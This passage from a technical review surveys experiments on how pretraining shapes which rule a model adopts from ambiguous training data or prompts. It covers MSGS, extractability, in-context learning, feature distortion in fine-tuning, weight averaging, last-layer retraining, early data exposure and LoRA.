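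Researchers borrowed this design from the study of how children learn grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) explain in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky took this as a sign that children have innate constraints on the grammars they consider. Language models seem to have no such built-in constraints, but pretraining might give them a similar preference for some rules over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have entirely different preferences from networks trained from scratch.

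### How much text it takes to change the preference

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MSGS, a set of 20 ambiguous tasks. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features are a main verb ending in "-ing", an adjective, an irregular past-tense verb, and a construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features are the presence of the word "the", "the" as the first word, "the" before "a", sentence length, and title case.

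In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither feature. The linguistic rule, which uses the verb, requires some grasp of sentence structure, since the main verb ends in "-ing" in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the two rules give it different labels. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model cannot succeed by recognising a template.

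A model might ignore a feature because it cannot detect it. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous tasks that each involved one feature, and excluded results for features the model could not learn.

They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three at each size. They also tested the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. After the fully ambiguous tests, they repeated the fine-tuning with a few counterexamples to the surface rule among the 10,000 training sentences, to see how many it took to change each model's choice of rule.

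| Words of pretraining text | Choice with no counterexamples | Counterexamples needed for the linguistic rule to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Mostly surface | Not complete even with 100 |
| 10 million | Mostly surface | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Mostly surface | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Mostly surface | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic more often, but still surface much of the time | Few or none |

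Most models could detect nearly all the features, and those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble only with the two hardest linguistic ones. The preference for linguistic rules appeared much later, somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. So a pretrained model can detect the features needed for the intended rule long before it tends to use them, as Tu and colleagues' results on HANS had suggested.

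The preference also varied with the pair of features. Most models chose linguistic rules over sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured title-style capitals over linguistic rules. Without counterexamples, RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually chose a linguistic rule over the word "the".

This is fairly good evidence that pretraining changes the prior in the direction most developers would want. But the estimate of how much pretraining text the change requires is rough. RoBERTa-base is a single pretraining run, and its text included news and web pages, while the models trained on less text used only Wikipedia and self-published books. Warstadt and colleagues also used smaller networks for some of the smaller text collections. Any of these differences could account for part of the jump after 1 billion words.

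Later results show that the amount of text is not the only factor. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, used a reduced version of MSGS. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on 10 million or 100 million words in the 2023 round had mostly negative scores, which indicate a preference for surface rules. One exception was ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT introduced in *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023). Its scores were high and positive, sometimes above those of Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. More text also usually helped. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports an overall MSGS score of 27.7 out of 100 for a model trained on 100 million words and −9.7 for the version trained on 10 million.

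These word counts understate how much training the models received. Bazin and colleagues point out that the first two rounds of the challenge did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text.

### Ease of extraction

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the rule a model adopts depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and on how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contain.

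To measure extractability, they train a classifier to detect a feature, starting from the pretrained model and using larger and larger blocks of data. At each stage they calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the next block of labels, given the classifier's predictions. The total is the feature's description length (MDL). A feature that the classifier learns quickly and accurately has a short one. They then compare the shortcut with the intended feature:

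$$\text{relative extractability}=\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{intended feature})}$$

The ratio is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on a small, non-pretrained network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the intended rule perfectly once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

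They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs that each combined an intended feature with a shortcut. One pair involved the word "ever", which usually needs a negation in the correct part of the sentence. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although both contain a negation. The shortcut was to accept any sentence with a negation.

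For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to classify the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. On pairs where the intended feature was easy to extract relative to the shortcut, the models followed the intended rule without any counterexamples.

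This helps to explain how BERT can represent subjects and objects and still rely on word overlap, which may be easier to extract. It also resembles Anguita and colleagues' finding that pretraining simple networks makes some features easier to use in fine-tuning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses newer terms for the same distinction. A feature's "predictivity" is how well it matches the label, and its "availability" is how easily a model can extract and use it. In an ambiguous training set, both features have perfect predictivity, so they can differ only in availability.

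Lovering and colleagues did not show that extractability causes the preference. That would require changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning and checking whether the model's choice changes. Their measure of the intended feature uses examples on which the shortcut fails, so a developer would have to know about the shortcut before using it.

How easily a feature can be extracted from a model after fine-tuning seems to be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts made the shortcut features easier to extract. The link between a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and the model's later use of it may hold more widely, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*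 (2023) extended it to reinforcement learning.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. It involves no fine-tuning seed, so any preference for one rule over the other must come from the model's earlier training or from the prompt.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 ambiguous examples. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They averaged each result over three random sets of examples and 1,200 test items for which the two features imply different labels.

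The first version, davinci, is a plain language model. The second, text-davinci-002, was also trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each followed the label the dataset was built around.

| Dataset's own label | Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment of a review | Source (film or restaurant site) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
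| Whether one sentence implies another | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Yes or no answer to a question | Word overlap with the passage | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Race mentioned in the comment | 53.0 | 50.9 |

Davinci and text-davinci-002 both strongly preferred sentiment to shallow features such as punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, davinci leaned towards the shallow feature and text-davinci-002 towards the dataset's own label. Large-scale pretraining had therefore not given davinci a general preference for meaning over word overlap. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have met similar tasks during its instruction training, but the two models also differ in pretraining data, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

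Si and colleagues also tried to make the models use the competing feature. They added an instruction, replaced the labels 0 and 1 with suggestive words such as "short" and "long", or replaced eight of the 16 examples with counterexamples to the dataset's own label. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which text-davinci-002 then used that feature.

| Feature they wanted the model to use | Ambiguous examples only | With an instruction | With suggestive labels | With eight counterexamples |
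|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a review | 7.6 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Length of a review | 1.4 | 18.9 | 72.3 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals in a review | 1.6 | 38.3 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Genre of a sentence pair | 34.1 | 75.8 | 96.6 | 75.7 |
| Word overlap in a sentence pair | 39.2 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 51.9 |

An instruction was enough when the feature concerned what the text was about. It helped much less with length and capitals, and not at all with word overlap. Davinci mostly did not follow instructions. When told to classify reviews by source, it did so 22.4% of the time, compared with 43.9% without the instruction.

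The weak effect of counterexamples is more surprising. In the linear models of the theory section, one counterexample settled the choice between rules. Here, half the prompt consisted of counterexamples, yet text-davinci-002 still used sentiment most of the time when the intended feature was length. When the intended feature was the final punctuation mark, eight counterexamples raised its use from 0.9% to only 2.0%. Si and colleagues think this suggests that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task instead of learning a rule from the examples. But unlike Warstadt and colleagues, they did not check separately whether the models could detect each feature, and they suspect that word overlap is hard for the models to recognise. Some of what looks like a strong prior for one feature may therefore be an inability to use the other.

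Similar preferences appear in numerical tasks. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 favoured increasing functions, though examples in the prompt could shift this preference.

### Newer models

GPT-3 is now several generations old, but more recent experiments, though different in design from those of Si and colleagues, suggest that ambiguous examples still leave open which rule a model will follow. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, using prompts that contained two, four or eight examples. The examples fit several rules in some prompts and pointed more clearly to one rule in others, while the test questions stayed the same. Both models were more accurate with the clearer examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. If pretraining had already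 settled the choice in favour of the intended rule, the ambiguous examples should have worked about as well.

*ALBI* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes logical rules to fit a set of examples. One task was to recover the rules of a standard method for analysing computer programs. The data contained no negative examples and so could not exclude overly general rules. Gemini produced the correct textbook rules on its first attempt, whereas Popper, a conventional rule-learning program, found a solution that fit the data by coincidence and would fail on larger programs. Pretraining made up for the missing negative examples, perhaps because the solution is in textbooks.

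The same system also erred in the opposite direction when GPT 5.4 Pro, at a stage that shortens the rules, simplified a correct rule into a wrong one that still passed the tests. On another task, about scoring a game, Gemini found the solution in one attempt when the data used meaningful names. With anonymous names it took four attempts, and the solution was more than twice as long. These are single illustrative cases, but they fit the idea that much of a language model's prior comes from recognising what a task is about.

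Newer models also tend to follow some parts of a prompt over others. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models 550 mathematical problems in which two descriptions of the same function disagreed. The models consistently followed formal statements over ordinary language or examples of inputs and outputs. A model may therefore follow a badly worded formula even when the user relies on examples to correct it.

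### Asking for the missing labels

A developer can use the pretrained model to find out which examples need a label, instead of relying on the prior. Tamkin and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which the model helps choose its own training data. They fine-tuned a model on a small labelled set, had it classify a larger pool of unlabelled examples, and added labels for those on which it was least confident. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process. They compared this with training the same model on randomly chosen examples.

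| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam | Animal species in photographs from new camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | Whether a photograph shows a person, with trees and buildings as shortcuts | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon | Star rating of reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

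On Waterbirds, the pretrained model selected birds with mismatched backgrounds for labeling far more often than chance, although nothing in the data flagged those images. When Tamkin and colleagues made mismatched backgrounds more common in the pool, the model's selections had less of an advantage over random selection. Image networks without pretraining did no better with examples they selected than with random ones, and sometimes did worse.

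The likely reason is that a pretrained network already represents both the bird and the background. Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate the four combinations of bird and background much better with pretrained features than without them. A network whose features do not separate these combinations cannot detect that some are missing from its labelled data.

*Plex* (2022) found a smaller benefit on other image tasks. Models pretrained on Google's JFT collection needed roughly 30% fewer labels than when the examples to label were chosen at random, and those pretrained on a large version of ImageNet needed about 20% fewer.

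Active learning requires a pool that contains informative examples and someone to label them correctly. Tamkin and colleagues found it no better than random selection on tumour and satellite images, which look very different from the pretraining photographs. It also requires the model to be uncertain where the rules disagree. If pretraining has made a model confident that blue squares belong with blue circles, the method may never select a blue square for labelling.

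### Who decides which rule is intended

In all these tests, researchers decide which rule is right. Warstadt and colleagues treat linguistic rules as desirable because most language applications need them, but someone separating headlines from ordinary sentences would want a model to use title-style capitals. Si and colleagues acknowledge that a user could have intended either feature. The preference of text-davinci-002 for sentiment helps a user who wants to sort reviews by sentiment, but it gives a user who wants to sort them by length the wrong answer on almost every review where the two features point to different labels.

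A stronger prior therefore reduces the number of examples needed when it matches the task and can increase that number when it does not. Each test covers only two rules, usually in artificial or carefully selected data. Warstadt and colleagues warn that the features they tested cover only a small part of the language.

Sometimes no rule is right. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) asked models to fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", where nothing indicates the person's gender. Many models' probabilities for male and female pronouns still changed with the year or the country. McMilin attributes this to selection bias in the pretraining text. For example, if access to education or public life depended more on gender in the past, men and women would not appear equally often in texts about each period, even though both existed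 in similar numbers. The models ranged from BERT to GPT-3.5, and a more than thousandfold difference in size had little effect on these correlations, while differences in post-training had a larger effect.

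## Experiments on how fine-tuning changes pretrained features

A pretrained model may have the features that the intended rule needs but lose them during fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained how this can happen and measured its effect on image classifiers.

### Why a new final layer causes distortion

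Their theoretical model has two linear layers. A matrix $B$, which comes from pretraining, turns an input $x$ into a few features. A new final layer $v$, whose weights start at zero or at random values, turns those features into the output $v^\top Bx$. With squared error, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = -2\,v\sum_{(x,y)}\left(y-v^\top Bx\right)x^\top$$

Every update to $B$ is therefore a combination of training inputs, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training examples, but not of inputs orthogonal to all of those examples. Both kinds of input share the same final layer, so as it adapts to the changed features, it stops fitting the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

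For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, which measure how square an object's outline and shadow are, with negative values for circles. The right output is twice their sum. The pretrained feature is $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b=(1,1)$, so the final layer only has to learn to multiply it by 2. But the fine-tuning photographs contain no shadows. They show only squares, with input $(1,0)$ and target 2, and circles, with input $(-1,0)$ and target −2.

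Linear probing keeps $b$ fixed and moves $v$ to 2, which also gives the right output for shadows. Full fine-tuning changes $b_1$ and $v$ together. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so if $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are small, $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at 1. Training ends when $vb_1=2$, which gives $b_1\approx1.60$ and $v\approx1.25$. $b_2$ does not change, so the output for a square shadow is 1.25 instead of 2.

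| Method | Final $b$ | Final $v$ | Output for $(1,0)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | (1.60, 1) | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Full fine-tuning, with $v$ learning 100 times as fast | (1.02, 1) | 1.96 | 2 | 1.96 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A classifier that used only the sign of the output would still classify a shadow on its own correctly, but it could make mistakes when an input combines familiar and unfamiliar evidence. For $(-1, 1.3)$, the right output is 0.6, while the fully fine-tuned model gives −0.38. Stopping early would not help with shadows, because $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

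The general theorem assumes a linear model, pretrained features within a distance $\epsilon$ of ideal ones, and a large shift. The training inputs must leave out more directions than the model has features, and the shifted data must include every direction. At every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on shifted data then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

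Here $k$ is the number of features, $w_\star$ is the true rule, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle $\theta$ is the largest between the space of pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The bound also depends on $\varphi$, which measures how far the final layer starts from the ideal one, and it is weaker when that layer starts closer.

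When the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing has no error on shifted data under mild conditions, while full fine-tuning from a random final layer always has some. This guarantee weakens when the features are flawed, because the error in the features and the error introduced by full fine-tuning can cancel. If pretraining had set $b_2$ to 1.6, linear probing would output 3.2 for a square shadow, while full fine-tuning would output the correct 2.0 by luck. On familiar data, full fine-tuning does better when the features are flawed, because it can correct them and linear probing cannot.

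### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten shifted datasets, using CLIP and other pretrained image networks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The gap was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, which developers would not normally have, raised full fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

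Probing first helps because it gives the final layer suitable weights before the other layers change. The remaining error is then small, so the gradients that change the features are small too. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188, while fine-tuning after probing moved them by 0.0011.

The same measurements fit the linear model less well in another respect. Full fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167, which is less than it moved those of familiar images, as the model predicts, but only slightly. In a deep network, then, fine-tuning also changes the features of unfamiliar inputs.

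Linear probing's advantage over full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large distribution shift. On CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. Full fine-tuning also scored higher on shifted animal photographs, 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues used an older pretrained network with weaker features.

Later work has found the opposite ranking on other shifts. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six kinds of training image. Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on shifted data, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. The other methods were fairly close to full fine-tuning. The pretrained features may have suited those tasks less well, in which case changing them would improve them. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that freezing the features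 is safer.

Linear probing before full fine-tuning does not always protect pretrained features. Boursier and Flammarion study a small network that lacks one feature its task needs. Linear probing gives the existing features the wrong output weights because they have to compensate for the missing one. When full fine-tuning then starts to learn the missing feature, those weights must change again, and the existing features change with them. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and 4,000 examples, probing first delayed this distortion, but the features ended up about as distorted as with full fine-tuning alone.

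Two other methods largely avoided distortion in the simulation. One used a much lower learning rate for the earlier layer than for the final one, as in the third row of the example above. The other penalised changes to the earlier layer's pretrained weights, much as Yang and Park penalised changes to activations. Every method except linear probing reached almost zero training loss, so these methods differed on test data because they reached different solutions that fit the training data.

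It is less clear that these remedies are better in practice. Kumar and colleagues found that probing first did better than either remedy on animal photographs, the only dataset on which they tested this. The pretrained features may have been nearly sufficient for that dataset, whereas Boursier and Flammarion designed their task so that the pretrained features were insufficient.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

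Because CLIP also works zero-shot, a developer has two usable models, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed combining the two. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

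They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when the developer knows nothing about the shift. The next table shows the percent accuracy of the largest CLIP model they used, both on ImageNet and averaged over five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8 | 76.9 |

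Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and lowered it by almost 5 on the shifted data. WiSE-FT kept the gain and more than recovered the loss. Some of the loss occurred even when only the final layer changed, so feature distortion cannot explain all of it. For instance, fine-tuning only the final layer lowered accuracy on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects from 89.0% to 85.3%.

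Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a useless model. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two models. When only the final layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that in this case the zero-shot model is more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged output tends to follow whichever model is more accurate on those images.

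The method can fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that an even mix of the weights was no longer close to optimal with its own fine-tuning method, and suggested that the weights may have left the region where such averages work.

Wortsman and colleagues also found a clear case of underspecification among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 produced models that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. So the fine-tuning settings can still determine how a pretrained model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

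### Retraining only the last layer

These shifted datasets don't show which rule a model uses. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on versions of the dataset that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

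| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

When the bird matches the background in 100% of training images, a network can fit the training set by using either one. The network mostly followed the background when the two conflicted, yet it recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its output for an image was roughly the sum of a bird score and a background score. The network had the features for both rules, but the background score was often large enough to outweigh the bird score.

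This suggests that retraining only the final layer could fix the problem. After fine-tuning, Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the final layer and trained a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group, keeping all other weights fixed. They compared this with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used to minimise worst-group error during training. The table again shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

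| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on data like the training set, where the shortcut does help. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

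In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods such as group DRO produce better features by retraining the last layer after each method and comparing the results. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ordinary fine-tuning from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method designed to protect rare groups beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by weighting existing features better.

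Pretraining made much more difference to the features. After last-layer retraining, a network that started from random weights reached 56% on Waterbirds, while one of the same kind pretrained on ImageNet reached 94%. The same comparison on CelebA gave 86% and 88%. The small difference on CelebA fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that pretraining adds little robustness there.

Pretraining alone can supply many of the features that are useful on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer, using balanced data, on an ImageNet network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and reached 88.2%. With a larger network and more pretraining data, they reached 94.0%, and fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to only 94.3%. They point out that the larger pretraining set includes many of the same bird species, so Waterbirds is a poor test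 of how well a method learns features.

### Where the open choice lies

In these cases, pretraining supplies features for both rules, and the task data determine how the last layer weights them. This supports the view that which rule a pretrained model follows still depends largely on the task data. It is also consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that good and bad fine-tunings of BERT diverge in the last few layers.

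Correcting which features the model relies on then takes little computation, but someone still has to decide which ones it should use. The developer must know what the shortcut is to assemble the balanced set, which contains the waterbirds on land and blond men that were rare or absent in training. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later method by Qiu and colleagues that avoids group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. This can work only if some of those examples contradict the shortcut.

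Retraining the last layer can't help if the network lacks the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. They could not accurately recover the vehicle from the network's features when the digit always matched the label, but when it matched in 99% of the images, they could do so almost as well as from a network trained without the digits. Pretraining may therefore matter most when the intended feature is hard to learn and isn't needed to fit the task data. Similarly, Yang and Park's models of city locations had no useful features to reweight if they lacked a shared map.

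A network can also represent a feature in a form that its last layer can't easily use. When an image's shape and texture suggest different classes, an ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Sometimes the feature is present only in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks can discard important attributes near the final layers, and that a classifier using selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that linear probes of vision transformers work better on intermediate layers than on the last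 one when the task data differ greatly from the pretraining data.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also leave a network with worse features than it had after pretraining, which makes retraining the last layer less effective. *Freeze then Train* (2022) traces this to noise that prevents even the right features from predicting the label perfectly. Whether the features get worse depends on how the noise affects the intended feature and the shortcut.

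*The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that, across four benchmarks, larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only when developers balanced the classes suitably. With some common balancing methods, worst-group accuracy fell as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing.

### Mixing task data into pretraining

All these remedies apply during or after fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether changing when a model is first trained on the relevant data can make a capability more durable. They trained language models in three stages: pretraining on general web text, post-training on a smaller specialised collection, and fine-tuning on different data. In some runs, they mixed part of the specialised collection into pretraining.

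In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on texts about music until the models stopped improving, and then on texts about chemistry. Right after the music post-training, models with and without early exposure to the music texts had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry training, however, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

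The models with early exposure had also been trained on more music text in total. To control for this, Feng and colleagues trained every model on each music text exactly once and varied only how many of the texts appeared in pretraining. Moving more of them to pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. Music performance after the chemistry stage was best when at least some of the texts appeared in pretraining.

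They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network in which some features matter only for the specialised task and others are shared between tasks. As in the diagonal networks of the theory section, the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, so if pretraining leaves both at zero, post-training cannot change them. The model then has to fit the specialised task by altering shared features, and later fine-tuning overwrites those changes. With early exposure to the specialised data, the model learns the specialised features during pretraining, and later fine-tuning does not change them because its data never activate them.

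This is a more extreme version of the penalty on unused features in those networks. Boursier and Flammarion's network could still learn its missing feature because the weights for that feature started small but nonzero. Real networks are probably closer to that case, so early exposure should make specialised features easier to learn but not be required.

The benefit mostly carried over to models with 1 billion parameters. The exception was FLAN, a set of instruction-following tasks, where early exposure helped the model retain its general abilities but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining the instruction training and learning the next task. The benefit returned with a more modern instruction collection.

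Feng and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot. Among examples that the model handled equally well before this fine-tuning, forgetting was about four times lower on those already familiar to the original pretrained model. This evidence is only correlational, since the familiar examples may differ in other ways.

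The experiments measured loss on each kind of text and did not test which of two rules a model had learned. Still, they show the pattern that relocation predicts. Models with nearly equal scores after post-training later behaved differently because of their pretraining data. The difference remained even though Feng and colleagues had continued post-training until the models stopped improving.

### When fine-tuning changes few weights

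Developers of large language models often avoid full fine-tuning altogether. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\gamma AC$$

Here $A$ has $r$ columns, $C$ has $r$ rows, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a small $r$ can reduce the number of trained weights to about 1% of the total, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

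Models seem to keep more of their earlier abilities with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but they also learn less. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review with its own experiments, cites evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting and changes a model's word predictions less than full fine-tuning does. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes results in which LoRA did substantially worse on programming and mathematics, where full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA correction.

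Fine-tuning can distort features even when it changes few weights. In the example with outlines and shadows, full fine-tuning changed one feature weight and the final layer, and a rank-one correction could make the same change to the feature. The size and direction of the change matter as well as its rank. The learning rate affects both, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* notes that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. Wortsman and colleagues also found that changing only the final layer can reduce a model's accuracy on shifted data, even though its features stay the same.

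Feng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA ($r=64$) for post-training their smaller models. Full fine-tuning generally gave a better trade-off between retaining the post-trained capability and learning the next task. Early exposure improved the trade-off with both methods, so the content of pretraining still mattered when post-training could make only low-rank changes.

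## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Changing the pretraining data is the most direct way to test whether pretraining removes underspecification or moves the choice between rules from fine-tuning to the pretraining data. If pretraining removes underspecification, broad pretraining datasets should work about equally well. If the choice has moved, models pretrained on different data can learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data. By contrast, repeated runs vary only the seed, and comparisons with models trained from scratch change many things at once, including how many useful features the network has.

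### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five differences between CLIP and earlier image classifiers that could explain CLIP's high effective robustness: the size of the training set, its content, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match each image with its own caption.

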